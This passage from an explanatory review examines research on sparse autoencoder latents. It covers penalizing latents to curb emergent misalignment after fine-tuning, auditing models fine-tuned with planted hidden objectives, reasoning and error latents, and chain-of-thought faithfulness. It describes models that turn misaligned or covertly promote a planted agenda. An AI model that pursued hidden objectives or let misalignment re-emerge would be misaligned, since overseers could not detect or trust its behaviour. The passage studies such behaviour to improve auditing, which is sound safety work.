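The scores of individual latents also don't explain why the penalty works. When the researchers increased the number of penalized latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13. Penalizing only the three latents added between the tenth and thirteenth places had a weak effect, so the drop came from penalizing enough latents together.

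With longer fine-tuning, misalignment returned even though the penalty on the chosen latents stayed near zero. The researchers repeated the selection procedure on one of the models where misalignment had returned, and found 20 latents with an average steering score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. Penalizing a larger set of 100 latents, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower. The latents found in the second search may have been too low in the first activation ranking to be included, or the model may have started using them only after the penalty discouraged it from using the original set. The experiment does not show which. Either way, a ranking made from one fine-tuned model did not cover all the latents that could produce misalignment.

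### One planted objective, three dictionaries

Even when the score is fixed, a latent's rank depends on the dictionary. Wu and Che (2026) tested this in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* by fine-tuning three versions of Mistral-7B, each with a known objective. One promoted a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, another argued for Ptolemaic astronomy, and the third advocated belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

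Their method starts with an atlas, a single dictionary trained on four other models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. To audit a new model, they keep the atlas fixed and fit only a linear decoder that rebuilds the new model's activity from the atlas's latents. They then train a small SAE on whatever the atlas fails to rebuild. Features common to many models should stay in the atlas, leaving the small SAE more room for what is peculiar to the new model.

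They compared this with an ordinary SAE trained on each fine-tuned Mistral and with a crosscoder trained on Mistral and Llama. In each dictionary, they ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between replies that expressed the objective and replies that did not, then noted the rank of the first latent related to the objective.

| Dictionary | Average rank of the planted feature | Median activation ratio of the top six latents | Training data for each new model |
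|---|---|---|---|
| Residual dictionary | 1 | 8.5 | 52,622 tokens for the decoder, plus 360 transcripts |
| Crosscoder | 9 | 10.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Ordinary SAE | 12 | 9.7 | 400 million tokens |

The planted feature's rank varied across training runs and prompt sets by about 5 places in the crosscoder and 6 in the SAE. In the residual dictionary, it ranked first every time, including in matching tests on Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and Che did not train the other two dictionaries for that model.

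The difference between first and twelfth place matters little for someone willing to read a dozen descriptions, but it matters more for an automatic procedure that uses only the top of the list. Wu and Che use the top six latents for their interventions, so a planted feature with an average rank of 9 or 12 would often fall outside that set.

The activation ratios compare how active the top six latents were on replies with and without the objective. The residual dictionary had the lowest median ratio of the three, so its top latents as a group did not separate the two kinds of reply more clearly than the others did. Its advantage was that fewer unrelated latents ranked above the planted feature.

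Wu and Che attribute this to the atlas, which absorbs common features of vocabulary and assistant replies that would otherwise compete for the top places. But the training data could also explain it, because they trained the residual dictionaries on the audit transcripts. For the dessert brand, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from transcripts about the planted objective. An SAE is likely to learn a latent for a brand that features in more than half of its training data, with or without an atlas. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would have separated the two explanations.

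The transcripts also make the task easier than a real audit. Wu and Che knew which prompts would bring out the objective, so the test measures how well each dictionary isolates a known behaviour. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would first have to find those prompts.

Steering confirmed that the residual latents could affect the behaviour. Subtracting a weighted sum of the top six directions throughout each reply reduced the share of replies that expressed the objective from 100% to 0%, averaged over the Mistral and Qwen models. The share fell abruptly, from 59% at strength 14 to 5% at strength 15. Control replies never expressed the objective, even without steering, so they provide little evidence about side effects. Wu and Che warn that such edits can make answers generic. They did not run the same test on the top latents from the other two dictionaries.

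The contents of the residual dictionary depend on which models were used to build the atlas. An atlas built with Qwen2.5-7B left 53% of the variance in that model's activity unexplained, while a second atlas built without it left 73% unexplained. In the second atlas's residual dictionary, Wu and Che found a group of Qwen latents for emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing the group reduced refusals on political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on social issues from 100% to 42%. They caution that if a model trained similarly to Qwen were added to the atlas, it might absorb these latents, and the same search would then no longer report them as unusual.

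## How does the score change explanations of reasoning and errors?

Reasoning and mistakes are hard to isolate because each tends to come with particular words, formats and topics. Written-out reasoning uses phrases such as "I need to" more often than ordinary text, and a model's wrong answers may cluster on one type of prompt. Association scores also pick up these differences.

### Three rankings of reasoning latents

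In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, George Ma and three colleagues took 1,000 passages from each of two collections of reasoning, one mathematical and one general, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. They recorded every latent's highest activation in each passage, which had at most 64 tokens. Their main experiments covered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B.

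They ranked latents mainly by Cohen's d, a difference in means that takes account of how much activations vary within each set:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

For one layer of Gemma-3-4B, they also tried two other scores. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random reasoning passage activates the latent more strongly than a random ordinary passage, so a value of 0.5 means that neither kind of passage tends to activate it more strongly. The frequency ratio is the share of reasoning passages that activate the latent above a threshold, divided by the same share for ordinary passages, with 0.01 added to each share before dividing.

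The top 100 latents had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. From this ranking alone, a researcher could have reported 100 reasoning latents in every layer tested. But in the Gemma 3 models, the rankings from the two collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents, which was a warning sign.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

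To test the top 100 latents, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated each one most strongly in reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. A latent that tracks reasoning should not respond much, because adding a few words does not make an ordinary passage contain reasoning. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by the method that had the largest effect on it.

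The table pools their results for 14 combinations of model, layer and collection, or 1,400 top-ranked places. Some latents appear more than once.

| Rise in activation after inserting words (Cohen's d) | Share of top-ranked latents |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 44% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of latents responded at least weakly, depending on the combination. Choosing the best of eight methods inflates these figures a little, but with 500 passages in each condition, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2.

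The result was weaker in older models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 43% to 56% of the selected latents responded, and at most 8% responded strongly.

The choice of ranking score made little difference in Gemma-3-4B. On the mathematical collection, 90% of the top latents by Cohen's d responded to inserted words, compared with 95% by ROC-AUC and 96% by frequency ratio. However, the latents in all three lists had to meet the same minimum Cohen's d and ROC-AUC before being ranked. The ROC-AUC and frequency-ratio lists also have the same average Cohen's d (0.830) and ROC-AUC (0.667), so they may contain the same latents in a different order. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of association score doesn't matter.

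### Counterexamples for the remaining latents

A latent can ignore individual words and still respond to a style of writing. For up to 20 of the remaining latents in each combination, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern the latent detects and write two kinds of text. The first was ordinary text with the pattern, which counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a reasoning passage paraphrased to remove the pattern, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

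None of the 248 latents tested this way met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. For example, one latent in Gemma-3-4B fired on a passage about packing fragile china because it contained the words "separately" and "individually". The latent did not fire on a reworded calculation of the time between half past ten and noon.

Some of the paraphrases removed more than style. One replaced first-person planning with a statement that machine learning benefits healthcare and a list of uses, and a latent for reasoning arguably should not fire on that. The researchers also did not run the procedure on latents already known to track an abstract concept, so it is unclear how many latents of any kind would pass ten rounds of adversarial testing. The tests show that the top-ranked latents depend heavily on wording, but they are less convincing as proof that none of these latents is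 related to reasoning.

Ma and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They treat a high association score as a hypothesis to test, and allow that a model's reasoning may be spread over many latents or that some latents may mix a verbal cue with part of the reasoning.

### Why sparsity might favour a recurring phrase

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose the model's activity on reasoning text has two parts. A recurring phrase always contributes the same amount along one direction. Everything else about the reasoning varies from passage to passage and is spread evenly over many other directions. The dictionary contains all of these directions, and the SAE chooses activations z to minimize

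squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of z)

The solution moves each activation towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose the phrase contributes 1, the rest has an average squared length of 1, and λ is 0.6. The phrase's activation is then 0.7, so the SAE keeps 49% of the phrase's squared length. If the rest is spread over 4 directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and the SAE keeps 35% of the rest's squared length. If it is spread over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, and the SAE keeps only 0.04%.

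A contrast score would then find the phrase and miss the rest, even with a perfect dictionary. The argument holds only if reasoning has no recurring parts of its own. If a model used the same internal step in many arguments, that step would also have a stable direction, and the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps the phrase.

### What remains of the steering evidence

The evidence for reasoning latents includes interventions as well as rankings. Several groups had found that steering with latents chosen by contrasts made a model's reasoning longer and the model more confident, and Galichin and colleagues, who designed ReasonScore, also used their latents for interventions. Ma and colleagues accept that such latents are useful for control, but object that a latent for the word "wait" could have the same effect. Adding its direction makes the model write "wait", and a model that has just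 written "wait" tends to go back over its work, which it could already do without the latent.

The steering results therefore still support the claim that these latents can change how a model writes out its reasoning, but not the stronger claim that they represent the reasoning itself.

ReasonScore's own selections also remain untested. Ma and colleagues used the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They found that 77% of the top latents on mathematical text and 59% on general text responded to inserted words. But they ranked the latents by Cohen's d, so these may not be the 46 that Galichin and colleagues judged to fit reasoning. Since ReasonScore selects latents that are active around ten chosen words, many of its selections would probably respond to inserted words too.

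The new study's own steering experiment adds little. The researchers steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three latents separately, at twice the latent's maximum activation. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Steering | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
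| Latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but two of the latents caused large drops on GPQA. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that steering damaged the model's output in general. The experiment tested only one strength, a large one, so it can't show whether gentler steering would help.

### A latent for "cryptographic keys"

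A single word can also produce a misleading explanation of a model's errors. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 Small 300 sentences about one person handing an object to another and had it name the recipient. It was right 79.7% of the time. They then ranked the 24,576 latents of a layer-8 dictionary by Cohen's d between failed and successful prompts.

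The top latent had a d of 2.93, and its average activation was about 56 times higher on failures. Its automatically generated label referred to cryptographic keys. The ranking and label suggest that a computer security concept was interfering with GPT-2's ability to keep track of people, an explanation Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first considered.

The latent fired almost exclusively on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those and on only 19 of the other 255, so the latent was a good marker of the difficult prompts. If it also caused the failures, ablating it should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

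Two further checks weakened the original explanation. A classifier trained on the model's raw activity predicted failure as well as one trained on the top 100 latents (ROC-AUC of 0.929 and 0.927, respectively). When the researchers left out the prompts with keys, the number of latents significantly associated with failure fell from 146 to 5, so most of the original ranking had described the effect of one word.

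Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that their failed ablation removed only one latent at one layer, so the cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several latents that fire together. The second possibility is plausible because the next nine latents scored almost as high, with d between 2.66 and 2.90. In four new sets of prompts they generated, the original latent never ranked first, but each latent that did had been in the original top ten. GPT-2 still failed on at least 75% of the prompts with keys in every set. The top latent probably changed because many latents responded to the same word, so ablating them as a group would have been a better test.

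They describe the latent as "not a sufficient cause" of failure, but ablation tests whether a latent is necessary.

### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Removing latents that track wording, before any intervention, should avoid this kind of mistake. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tried this with Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets, using three prompt templates and several answer orders. They measured the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

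Latent activations on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.715. If the researchers had stopped at this result, they could have presented the most predictive latents as the source of the errors.

They instead gave each latent four scores for how much its activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or text. They rejected a latent if any of its scores was above the 80th percentile among the latents tested. This cutoff is relative, so if the four scores were unrelated, 59% of latents would fail (1 − 0.8⁴), even if no latent depended much on any of these things.

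Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this screen and met the other requirements, such as predicting errors in at least two datasets. The researchers kept the 300 most predictive and then chose 55 whose decoder directions pointed clearly towards or away from the correct letter, or had a large but inconsistent alignment with it. They edited these latents one at a time, on the question or the answer options. They set the activation to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same edits to random latents that were active on the test questions.

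| Result of editing one latent | Screened latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 0.158% | 0.089% |

The first two differences were larger than chance would explain, but the third was not. The screened latents affected the model's preferences more, but they were useless for repairing errors. In total, 41,280 edits corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct answers wrong.

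After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences, even the advantage in margin remained clear only for edits to the answer options. On the last token of the prompt, random latents changed the margin more than screened ones did (0.237 compared with 0.154).

The direction of the effects was also unreliable. The average change in margin was close to zero because edits that helped the correct answer roughly balanced edits that hurt it. When the researchers changed the prompt template or reordered the answers, the screened latents were not detectably more consistent in direction than the random ones. A latent that favours the right answer in one format may therefore favour a wrong answer in another, which makes it a poor candidate for an error mechanism.

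### Better prediction without better correction

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. Their version selects latents by how directly they promote the correct or the wrong letter at the last token of the prompt, then trains a classifier to predict errors from those latents. Of the 711 latents the classifier used, 679 (95.5%) failed the screen in every setting where it used them.

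These latents predicted errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.775, though sets of random latents reached 0.761. At the same token, these latents moved the margin by an average of 1.76, far more than the screened or random latents did, so ranking by effect on the margin would have placed them above both groups. But they corrected only 0.33% of wrong answers, which the researchers could not distinguish from the rate for either comparison group, and they changed the probability of the correct letter by only about half a percentage point on average.

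The large changes in margin may come partly from how often the latents fire. The median HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts, versus about 0.13% for the screened and random latents, and the comparison did not adjust for this difference.

Failing the screen doesn't prove that a latent is irrelevant to errors, either. If a model answers wrongly because it prefers the letter A, a latent that tracks the letter may be part of the cause. The screen would reject that latent, even though it might be what an auditor needs to find. The 95.5% figure therefore shows how closely the predictive latents are tied to format and content, but not whether that tie is a confound or explains the errors.

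### Overlap between stated reasoning and direct answers

The same gap between association and effect appears when researchers compare whole sets of latents. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model uses the same latents when it writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) as when it answers directly. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on four question sets, with and without a chain of thought, and kept the questions where both runs gave the same answer.

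The two runs had similar latent activations at the answer position, with a median cosine similarity between 0.62 and 0.93, depending on the model and question set. Readers could easily mistake this similarity for evidence that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all the latents that were active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the direct answer fell. Among examples with above-median similarity, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if similarity and effect were unrelated. The difference is four percentage points, or 8% in relative terms, and it refers to the share of examples with a large effect, not the share of latents that had an effect.

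A ceiling effect may partly explain the weak relationship. For both Qwen3 models on the ARC-Easy science questions, the median fall in probability was about 1.00, which leaves little variation for similarity to predict. But the relationship was also weak for Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, where the median fall was only 0.12 and high similarity raised the chance of a large effect by 3%.

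The shared latents did matter as a group. In Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, ablating them lowered the answer's probability by more than 0.9 on average. Ablating latents active only in the direct run, chosen so that their combined contribution had about the same length as that of the shared latents, lowered it by 0.14. However, ablating an equal number of the most strongly active latents, whether shared or not, also lowered it by more than 0.9. Overlap with the chain of thought was thus no better than ranking by activation for finding latents that the answer depended on.
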